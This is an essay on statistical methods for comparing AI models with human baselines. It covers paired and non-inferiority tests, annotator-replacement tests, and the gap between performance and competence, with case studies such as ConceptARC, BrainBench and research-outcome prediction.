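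Researchers often test only for a difference, fail to find a significant one and report that the model matches people. Suppose that people get 40 of 50 items right and the model gets 35. If only one of them is right on 15 of the items, the difference is not significant (p = 0.30). But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from the model being about 23 points behind to 3 points ahead. The model could be much worse than people, and 50 items are too few to rule that out. Treating a non-significant result as a match also makes a match easier to report in a small study, because the fewer items people answer, the less likely researchers are to find a significant difference.

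On a large benchmark, a model can be significantly less accurate than people and still be non-inferior by a five-point margin. Both results hold if the confidence interval puts the model between 1 and 3 points behind, because the whole interval is below zero but within the margin. A paper should report the interval so that readers can see this.

### Items that only one side gets right

Items that the model and the people both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is more accurate. The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, therefore uses only the items that one side gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two sides are equally accurate, each of these items is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. In the example, only the people were right on ten items and only the model was right on five. Fifteen coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 10–5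 about 30% of the time, which gives the p-value of 0.30.

This test needs a single list of right and wrong answers from each side, such as one model run and one majority vote, and it treats the panel as fixed. To compare the model with the average individual, or to generalise to other people, researchers can use the pigeonhole bootstrap, which resamples people and items separately. For each resample, they subtract the people's average accuracy from the model's accuracy on the same resampled items. The 5th and 95th percentiles of several thousand of these differences give a 90% interval, but it tends to be too narrow with only five people.

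The choice of what to resample or average can change the conclusion. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers rated research projects based on ideas from people or AI. When the analysis treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on four measures, including effectiveness and the overall score. When it used one average score for each of the 43 ideas, no difference was significant. The second analysis is safer for a claim about ideas in general. The paper concludes that the study lacked the statistical power to confirm a difference.

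### Which of two research ideas works better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict research results better than experts. Each item gives a research goal and describes two ideas, for example two ways to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The correct answer is the idea that won on more benchmarks in the published results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and combined it with a tool that searched earlier papers. This system was right on 77% of the 1,585 test pairs.

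For the human baseline, Wen and his co-authors chose 45 pairs of ideas from five topics in natural language processing (NLP) and recruited 25 researchers, five per topic, 68% of whom had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each pair and earned $50 each. Wen's team excluded three of the 225 answers because the researchers had already read about both ideas.

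| | Pairs right, of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best researcher in each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45–73% |

According to the paper, the system beat the experts "by a large margin". Its lead over the majority vote was seven pairs, or 15.6 points. The two intervals overlap, but they don't account for both sides having judged the same pairs, so the overlap doesn't settle whether the two differ. The result of the paired test depends on how many pairs only one side got right, which the paper does not report.

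| Pairs that only one side got right | Split | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7–0 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 9–2 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 11–4 | 0.12 |
| 23 | 15–8 | 0.21 |

The system's lead over the vote is probably not significant. It is significant at the 5% level only if there were nine or fewer pairs that just one of them got right, in which case the vote got at most one pair right that the system got wrong. If their errors were independent, there would be about 23 pairs that just one of them got right. The vote was no better than a coin toss, so there is little reason to expect nearly all its correct answers to be on pairs the system also got right.

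The system's two-pair lead over the best researchers can't be significant, because the p-value is at least 0.5 however much their correct answers overlap. Wen and his co-authors picked these researchers by their scores on the same 45 pairs. The researchers' 60% accuracy is no sign of skill, because the best of five people guessing on nine pairs each would average 69%.

If the true lead is about 15 points and the errors are close to independent, a study would need about 160 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. At the same rate of pay, that would have cost about $4,400 instead of $1,250. The system's score on the full test set leaves little doubt that it can do the task, but the comparison is weak because the human score comes from very few pairs.

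It is also unclear how typical the 45 pairs were. The paper calls them a "challenging" subset in one place and describes sampling them from each topic in another. A system with 77% accuracy would score 64.4% or less in only about 4% of random draws of 45 pairs, so either this draw was unlucky or these pairs were harder for the system than most. If Wen and his co-authors chose pairs that were hard for the system, the comparison favours the people.

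### A stricter rule for the model

Some models favour an option because of its position, so Wen and colleagues asked the system about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. The human researchers answered each pair once.

The chance level differs under these two rules. A person who guesses scores 50%. A model that guesses independently each time scores 25%, because it has to be right in both orders. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero. A model that guesses but keeps the same choice when the order changes scores 50%.

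The rule puts the system at a disadvantage. When the system changes its choice of idea after the swap, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If it did this on all 16 pairs it missed, its ordinary accuracy would be (29 + 8)/45, or 82%. If it never did, its ordinary accuracy would be 29/45, or 64%. The true figure lies in that range and would be fairer to compare with the accuracy of people who answered once.

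The rule also affects the paper's claim that untrained models did no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about twice what independent guessing would give. Its accuracy in a single order could have been from 52% to 76%, so it may have done better than guessing.

### Later work on predicting research results

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same swapping rule and gave the chance level as 25%. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards. The trained model scored 77.1% on their own test set, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training.

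Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues. They point out that this is 16 points above GPT-4.1 without training, but it is well below the 77% that Wen and colleagues reported for their trained system. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% on these pairs when it answered without reasoning. A score that far below 25% suggests that it was choosing almost entirely by position.

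Current frontier models do well on a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of 269 ideas. The actual results explained about half of the variation in its predictions, and it underestimated large changes. These percentages are not comparable with those for idea pairs, because each item compares a change with the existing program, and in half of the cases the models proposing the changes were trying to make the score worse.

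In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. A fair human baseline for such a system would give people the same records of those experiments.

Neither Mule and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues tested people, but Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did in *TasteVal*, on a broader task. They recruited 24 experts to work on eight research problems, with at least two on each. The experts and the models designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them. The baseline for each problem was the best expert's attempt. Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval excludes 1, which supports the claim that the model was better.

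Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by resampling the problems and then the model's runs within each problem. They did not resample the experts, so the interval does not reflect how much the baseline would have changed with different experts. That change could be large, since each problem had only two or three experts.

People may also have some ability to tell which results are predictable, even if their average accuracy doesn't show it. In a study of natural-science experiments, Sehwag and colleagues found that experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. A repeat of the idea-pair study could ask people to rate how predictable each result is, with almost no extra effort.

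### How many items a non-inferiority test needs

Researchers can estimate the number of items with this formula:

items = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / margin²

D is the share of items that either the model or the people get right, but not both. The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% error rate, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the model and the people are equally accurate. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, D is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

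| Margin | Non-inferiority, D = 32% | Non-inferiority, D = 16% | Equivalence, D = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 790 | 400 | 1,100 |
| 10 points | 200 | 100 | 270 |
| 20 points | 50 | 25 | 70 |

The third column shows that the test needs fewer items when people and models find the same items hard. Researchers can estimate D from a pilot, but they shouldn't assume it will be low. Showing equivalence takes more items because the test has to rule out the model being either meaningfully better or meaningfully worse than people.

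With 50 items, a study can reliably rule out only that the model trails people by 20 points or more. If people score 80%, this would show only that the model scores above 60%, and few readers would call that a match.

These numbers apply only to the people tested. For a claim about people in general, a five-point margin requires a standard error of about 2.0 points or less. With the 8-point spread between people assumed in the previous section, that takes at least 16 people, however many items each one answers, so five are not enough.

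The margin should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do. If people are wrong on 20% of items, a model that is wrong on 30% is only ten points less accurate but makes 50% more errors. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough for almost any model to pass.

Passing a non-inferiority test also means little if the people were bad at the task. If the NLP panel's true accuracy was 49%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would pass given enough pairs. Researchers should therefore check that the human score is clearly above chance before testing whether a model is no worse.

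### The alternative annotator test

Some tasks, such as rating how supportive a reply is, have no answer key. For these, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model could replace a human annotator. The test compares how well each person agrees with the rest of the group to how well the model does.

The test needs at least three people, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. For a classification task, it works as follows:

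1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people chose the model's label and what share chose the left-out person's label.
2. Count how often the model did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin. If so, the model "wins" against that person.
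4. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing an expert with a model saves more money and effort.

Suppose three people and a model label 100 items. The test leaves out one person, Ana, and compares how well she and the model agree with the other two. The model agrees better on 12 items, Ana agrees better on 15, and they tie on 73. Ties count for both, so the model's rate is 85% and Ana's is 88%. If Ana is a crowdworker, the margin is 0.1, the p-value is 0.09, and the model does not win. If she is an expert, the margin is 0.2, the p-value is below 0.001, and the model wins with the same answers.

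Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. When they set the margin above 0.3, the models they examined passed in almost every case, and when they set it below 0.05, the models failed on every dataset but one. A paper that uses the test should justify its margin and report the result for at least one other value.

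The test can be too easy if people label carelessly, because they then agree poorly with one another and a model can beat each of them without being very good. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the people agreed and, if agreement was low, to use a smaller margin and more items.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test compares the model with one person at a time, so it needs enough labels from each person. Crowdworkers often label only a few items each, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data by checking whether a panel of people keeps its level of agreement when a model replaces one member.

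The items need at least three human labels each, but the labels can come from different people. With panels of three, the steps are:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset has, with replacement, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy of these labels in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random for each item.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels.
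4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above about 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01, so the test is stricter on tasks where people agree closely.

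Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. Among models that were more accurate than the people, 88% passed with 100 items and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed. On 20 real datasets with 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed with the standard prompt.

In 49 of those 71 cases, replacing a person with the model raised the panel's agreement. A non-inferiority test allows this, but a model would fail an equivalence test if it raised agreement too much. The non-inferiority test is right if the aim is one good label per item, because higher agreement is then welcome. If the aim is to show how people's opinions vary, higher agreement is a fault, and Omar and colleagues provide an equivalence version of the test for this purpose.

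They also suggest testing each group of annotators separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models, each using its best prompt, passed when tested against the whole pool of annotators. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups.

### Agreeing with people and being right

Neither of these tests uses an answer key. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test on a classification task always gives the majority's label, even on items the majority gets wrong. A model that is always right does worse on those items.

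This matters little when people are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with both human labels and an answer key. The average person was right on 94% of the images. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed AltRA-Test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

When people share wrong beliefs, they can agree closely and still have low accuracy. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which of two designs had done better in trials with real users. They agreed well, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.53, but their individual accuracy was 48.5% and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. A model that copied the majority would pass the alternative annotator test with a perfect record but be right less than half the time. Omar and colleagues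 acknowledge that their test also can't detect errors that a model shares with people.

The NLP researchers are a less clear case. They agreed with their majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But each person's answer counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. If the researchers chose the two options about equally often, their agreement corresponds to an alpha between roughly 0.1 and 0.25. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2, because there may be no shared judgement for a model to preserve.

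For a benchmark with a reliable answer key, researchers should score both people and models against the key and use the paired or non-inferiority test. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test for known answers, which sets the margin to zero. When there is no key, passing their test supports using the model as one more annotator from the same pool, but a claim about accuracy needs separate evidence that the people were right.

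## What an equal score shows about competence

A model can match people on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is the score on a test, from competence, which is the general ability behind it. A student can score well by copying the answers, or fail because of nerves despite knowing the material.

A good exam score is usually strong evidence that a person is competent. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will reveal the mistake.

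"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents each way of understanding a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. One function, f*, is correct. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if their f is f*. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person does could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong f.

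Mancoridis and her co-authors asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when they had to judge whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing examples. The study's framework assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That is doubtful, since people sometimes recite definitions they can't apply. A human baseline on the same tasks would show how often this happens.

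### Four premises and their tests

To conclude from an equal score that a model has the ability, researchers have to assume four things. Each assumption has a test.

| Premise | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The items measure the ability | Partial inputs, such as a reading question without its passage | Accuracy stays well above chance |
| People succeed by using the ability | Ask people to explain their answers | Their reasons have little to do with the ability |
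| The model's method carries over to new cases | Altered items, and explanations from the model | The model's accuracy falls much more than people's |
| The items were not in the training data | New items, written after the model's training | The model does worse on them, although people find them no harder |

Most of these tests are inexpensive, because researchers can run altered items and partial inputs on models for the whole benchmark and need people only for a small sample, to check whether the alteration makes the items harder in general. If a model falls from 90% to 75% on altered items while people fall from 80% to 78%, about 13 points of the model's 15-point loss need another explanation. If people also lose 15 points, the model's loss is not evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

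Tests with new items require larger samples. With 50 old items, 50 new ones and an accuracy of about 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 8 points, so only a drop of about 16 points or more would be distinguishable from sampling error. Altered versions of the same items usually allow a more precise comparison, because researchers can compare each item with its own original.

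None of the four premises requires the model to work the way people do. Comparing their errors item by item tests that separate question.

### A task that a network solved without the ability

Funke and colleagues applied two of these tests to a simple visual task, deciding whether an outline made of straight lines was closed. Each image also contained short open lines as distractors. People were right 88.4% of the time. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that the researchers had trained further on such images, was right 99.95% of the time.

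Vision scientists believe people do this task by combining information from along the whole line. To test whether the task requires this, Funke and her co-authors trained a network that could use only small patches of the image, 33 pixels wide. It still reached almost 90% accuracy. The network had learned to treat a loose end on a short line segment as a sign of an open outline, which worked because the distractors had only longer segments. The items therefore did not reliably measure the ability to follow an outline.

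This doesn't show that ResNet-50 used the same shortcut. When the researchers changed the distractors so that many had short segments, the patch network failed but ResNet-50 still did well. A partial-input test shows that a shortcut exists, but researchers need altered items to find out whether a particular model depends on it.

ResNet-50 handled curved outlines and outlines with more edges, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different colour or width. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. The network's failure to generalise to these images was not apparent from its near-perfect score on the original task.

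### ConceptARC: right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues studied reasoning models by asking for explanations. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. The puzzles cover 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside or top and bottom.

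The models had to produce the output grid and state the rule that turned each example input grid into its output grid. They received the grids either as images or as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. The human answers came from an earlier study in which online participants saw images, drew the output grid and described their rule. All scores are for a single attempt.

Given the puzzles as text, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them, compared with 73.0% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.2%. Claude's score rises to 72.5%, nearly level with people, if correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

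Beger and his co-authors then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave this rule, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit all the examples, although the digits were arbitrary labels for colours.

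The table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids. The models received text, and "tools" means that they could write and run Python code.

| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with tools | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
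| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with tools | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Beger and colleagues report that 27% of o3's correct grids (with tools) came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. The human figure counts unclear and missing rules as acceptable. Excluding those cases raises it to 9%, still far below 27%. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme case is unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on getting a usable explanation from everyone.

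When only correct grids with an intended rule count, o3 without tools goes from four points ahead of people to between 1 and 15 points behind. It scores 53% across all the puzzles, and people score between 54% and 68%, depending on how the unclear rules are counted.

A model may not have found its answer by using the rule it states. Beger and his team checked whether the rules matched the grids, including the incorrect grids, and found that they did in 92–98% of the cases with text. This rules out explanations unrelated to the answer, but a model could still have found the grid in some other way and then described it. The rules also varied between runs. On 48 puzzles that each model attempted three times, all three rules fell into the same category only about 55% of the time. The overall percentages were stable, so they are better evidence than any single example.

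The researchers mention several other limits. Sorting the rules required judgement, and four annotators who sorted the same 192 rules agreed on 85% of them on average. The study also lacks rules for the puzzles that people got wrong. It covers one benchmark, did not use the highest reasoning settings and tested models from 2025. People were not given the puzzles as digits. If they had been, they might have found numerical shortcuts too, which is one reason for matching the conditions. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning a different inference, that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction. Their evidence does weaken that inference.

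### Is it a bias to demand human methods?

Millière and Rathkopf would object to treating every unintended rule as a failure. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. On this view, a model's competence depends on how widely its method works, whether or not people use that method. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general procedure for addition could, even if no person had ever used that procedure.

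Beger and colleagues partly agree, since they don't call the unintended rules wrong and accept that unusual methods can be valuable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Their data also allow a rough test of how widely the rules work, because each rule had to fit a new grid as well as the examples. When o3 (without tools) stated an intended rule, its grid was correct about 97% of the time, compared with only about 61% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The unintended rules therefore seem worse by Millière and Rathkopf's own standard, although part of the difference may arise because harder puzzles led to both unintended rules and wrong grids.

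A preliminary experiment with altered items gives further evidence. Beger and his co-authors replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer model. On the original ARC, its accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The puzzles were logically the same, so a solver who ignored the numerical values of the digits should have done equally well.

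The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles had made the model overfit to the usual digits. They may be right, but models might also read grids of punctuation less accurately than grids of digits. Shuffling the digits, for example by turning every 3 into a 7, would separate these explanations because it changes the numbering but keeps the format. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score when symbols replaced the digits, and was still well above the 48% that online workers averaged on their first attempt at the same ARC puzzles in the study by LeGris and colleagues.

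### Low scores can hide ability

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a low score always shows a lack of ability. They think researchers who study models are quick to question a good score but rarely question a bad one, whereas psychologists who study people question both.

They also discuss two causes of misleading failures besides demands unrelated to the ability. One is too little computation. An experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who needed larger jars for home-made lamps. With a few internal processing steps the model preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The other cause is interference. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2, first memorise individual answers and later develop a general method. For a while they still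 fail on new sums because the memorised answers interfere with the method.

Scores on the image version of ConceptARC greatly understate how often the models found the intended rule. o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles from images but stated the intended rule for about 30%. With Python, o3 solved 29.2% and stated the rule for 40.0%, while Gemini had a larger gap, solving 5.8% and stating the rule for 23.5%. Many of the failures came from misreading the image, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong.

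Whether such failures matter depends on the ability being claimed. A misread grid is weak evidence against a model's ability to reason abstractly, because that ability doesn't include reading grids correctly. Solving visual puzzles does, and a company that needs a model to work from images would be right to count the error. Researchers should decide which of a task's demands are part of the ability before they see the results.

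Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to see which mechanism produces an answer. They warn that this can also mislead, because researchers may find a humanlike mechanism that contributes little to what the network does. Altered items are more practical for most people who make small baselines.

### BrainBench: a higher score with different errors

BrainBench tests whether people and models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the result in a copy of each, for example from "increases" to "decreases". People and models then have to pick the original from each pair.

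The researchers recruited 202 neuroscience experts and kept 171 after checks for attention and cheating. The experts had an average of ten years' experience and were right on 63.4% of items. Answers from those in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on an item were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the human average. Instead of asking the models a question, the researchers measured each model's perplexity on the abstracts, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as its choice.

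The models and the people probably found different items hard. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty for a model and its difficulty for people averaged only 0.15, while between two models it averaged 0.75. Part of this gap comes from noise, because the experts gave only about five answers per item (1,011 in total), too few to measure an item's difficulty precisely. If the true difficulty for people had a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation without this noise would be about 0.2, which is still very low.

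#### Did the models know the answers already?

In one of several checks for memorisation, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, scientific articles from that data looked much the same as texts from outside it. The check can therefore detect a famous speech that appears many times in the training data, but not an abstract that appears once.

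Two further checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which had more chance of appearing in the training data, than on later ones. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without any preprints or BrainBench items, also beat the experts. Together, these results strongly support the premise that the models had not simply learned the answers. The researchers also dropped the answers of people who recognised an abstract, which helped keep prior exposure from affecting the human score.

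#### Did the models use the whole abstract?

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the changed results, and they also did worse when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. They must therefore have used the background and methods of the particular study, not just a general sense of which findings sound plausible. This supports the premises that the items measure more than the ability to spot edited sentences and that the models' method also works on studies they have not seen.

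It is less clear that the items measure the ability to predict results. Scientists write an abstract after they know what they found, and they may choose the background to fit the results. Luo and colleagues told the item writers to avoid changes that the rest of the abstract gave away, but the framing could still contain subtle hints. A stricter test would give people and models only a study plan written before the experiment.

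The checks also provide no evidence about how the experts chose, because the experts rated their confidence but did not explain their answers. The checks do not show that the models reason as scientists do, either. *Large language models surpass human experts* makes the narrower claim that models have learned general patterns in how neuroscience studies turn out.

A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text in reverse order. They did at least as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text. People don't learn neuroscience by reading papers backwards, so the models trained on reversed text are very unlikely to have reached their scores the way people do.

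### Measuring agreement in errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can fail on the same items or on completely different ones. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because two accurate judges are bound to agree on most items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

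Two judges agree on an item if they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement, the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The table shows three possible results.

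| Both wrong | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

In the middle row, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), when two judges are equally accurate, κ is the share of items, here half, on which one judge would have to copy whether the other was right or wrong, while answering independently on the rest.

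This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. If the person gets 80% right and the model 95%, κ can't exceed 0.35, even if the person misses every item the model misses. If the model gets everything right, κ is 0 whatever the person does. A low κ may therefore mean only that the model is more accurate. Klein and colleagues recommend items on which people score around 75%, and no more than 90%.

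They also recommend at least 1,000 answers from each judge, because κ is very noisy. Even with 400 answers, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. With the 50 items of a typical small baseline, it would be nearly 0.6 wide, so only a very large difference would be detectable. In a study that small, reading the items that only one side got wrong is likely to be more informative than calculating κ.

#### What κ to expect between people

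People don't agree perfectly with one another, so a model's κ with a person should be compared with the κ between people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group parts of an image into wholes, κ between two people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across pairs. A model with a κ of 0.3 against one person would be within that range.

Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks of the time agreed closely with one another but had a κ close to zero with people in two of their three main experiments. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger set of 52 networks from 2021 and confirmed that people agree with other people more than with networks, but most of the differences between individual networks were too small to be reliable. *LAION-C* (2025), which used newer vision models and different distorted images, reports κ values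 between 0.15 and 0.45.

Some recent models make errors much more like people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, whether Claude Opus 4.6 got an item right had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of people who got it right. The correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model that was more accurate than people. Because the similarity varies, researchers have to measure it for each model and task.

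#### What agreement in errors can show

Geirhos and colleagues argue that making the same errors is necessary but not sufficient for two judges to have the same strategy. They give the example of two sorting programs that work in entirely different ways but always produce the same list. A high κ therefore doesn't prove that a model works the way people do.

If people's errors are mostly slips of attention, two people who reason identically will slip on different items, and their κ will be close to zero. A low κ between a person and a model is therefore good evidence that they use different methods only if κ between people is clearly higher.

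Differences between types of item are often easier to interpret than a single κ. On ConceptARC's puzzles about removing noise from a pattern, people solved 89% and o3 with tools solved 47%. On the puzzles about counting, people solved 61% and o3 solved 80%. Their overall scores were nevertheless similar, at 73.0% for people and 75.6% for o3. These figures are imprecise because there are only 30 puzzles of each type, but differences of 42 and 19 points in opposite directions are hard to explain if people and o3 used the same method.

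### Human-level, human-like and reliable

An equal score on a benchmark supports only the claim that a model is human-level on items of that kind. It doesn't show that the model is human-like, meaning that it reaches its answers the way people do or makes the same mistakes. A pocket calculator, for example, is far above human level at multiplication but not at all human-like. A model could also be human-like and score poorly, if it perfectly imitated a careless student.

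For many users that is enough. If a model is right on 95% of a random sample of a company's emails, it should be right on about 95% of the next batch from the same source, whatever method it uses. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this, and point out that nobody credits a program that classifies X-rays with an understanding of vision. The company needs good evidence of accuracy, a correct answer key and items that resemble its future work. It doesn't need to know whether the model understands emails. But it should label a fresh sample periodically, since a shortcut that works today may stop working when the emails change.

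The company should also check which errors the model makes, because a model and a person can be equally accurate but make errors that differ in harm. In *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026), five education experts and several models predicted whether a teacher's response to a classroom problem had failed, worked for a short time or worked in the long term. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, was right on 58.0% of 310 cases, about the same as the weakest experts. But the experts as a group recognised 72% of the long-term successes, while the models recognised only 50%. The experts made many of their mistakes by taking failures for short-term successes.

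Štefánik and his co-authors collected the models' and experts' answers differently, which may explain part of this. The models chose one of three outcome labels, while the experts rated how appropriate each response was from −2 to +2. Only a rating of −2 counted as a prediction of failure, so an expert who avoided extreme ratings would have missed most failures. Asking the experts to choose from the same three labels would show whether the errors really differ.

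Similarity to people matters more for some uses. A model that stands in for survey participants needs to make the mistakes people make as well as give the correct answers they give. Supervising a model requires predicting where it will fail, which is harder if it fails on items that people find easy. If future items will differ unpredictably from the test items, a model that uses the same method as people is safer, because people's experience gives some idea of how far that method generalizes.

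In other cases it is better if the errors differ. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined the answers of neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models on 100 further BrainBench items, giving more weight to confident answers. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though people were less accurate than each model alone. A person and a model also did better together than two models, whose errors overlapped more. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person did not reliably help. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only slightly better than people, because a person would have added less to a much stronger model.
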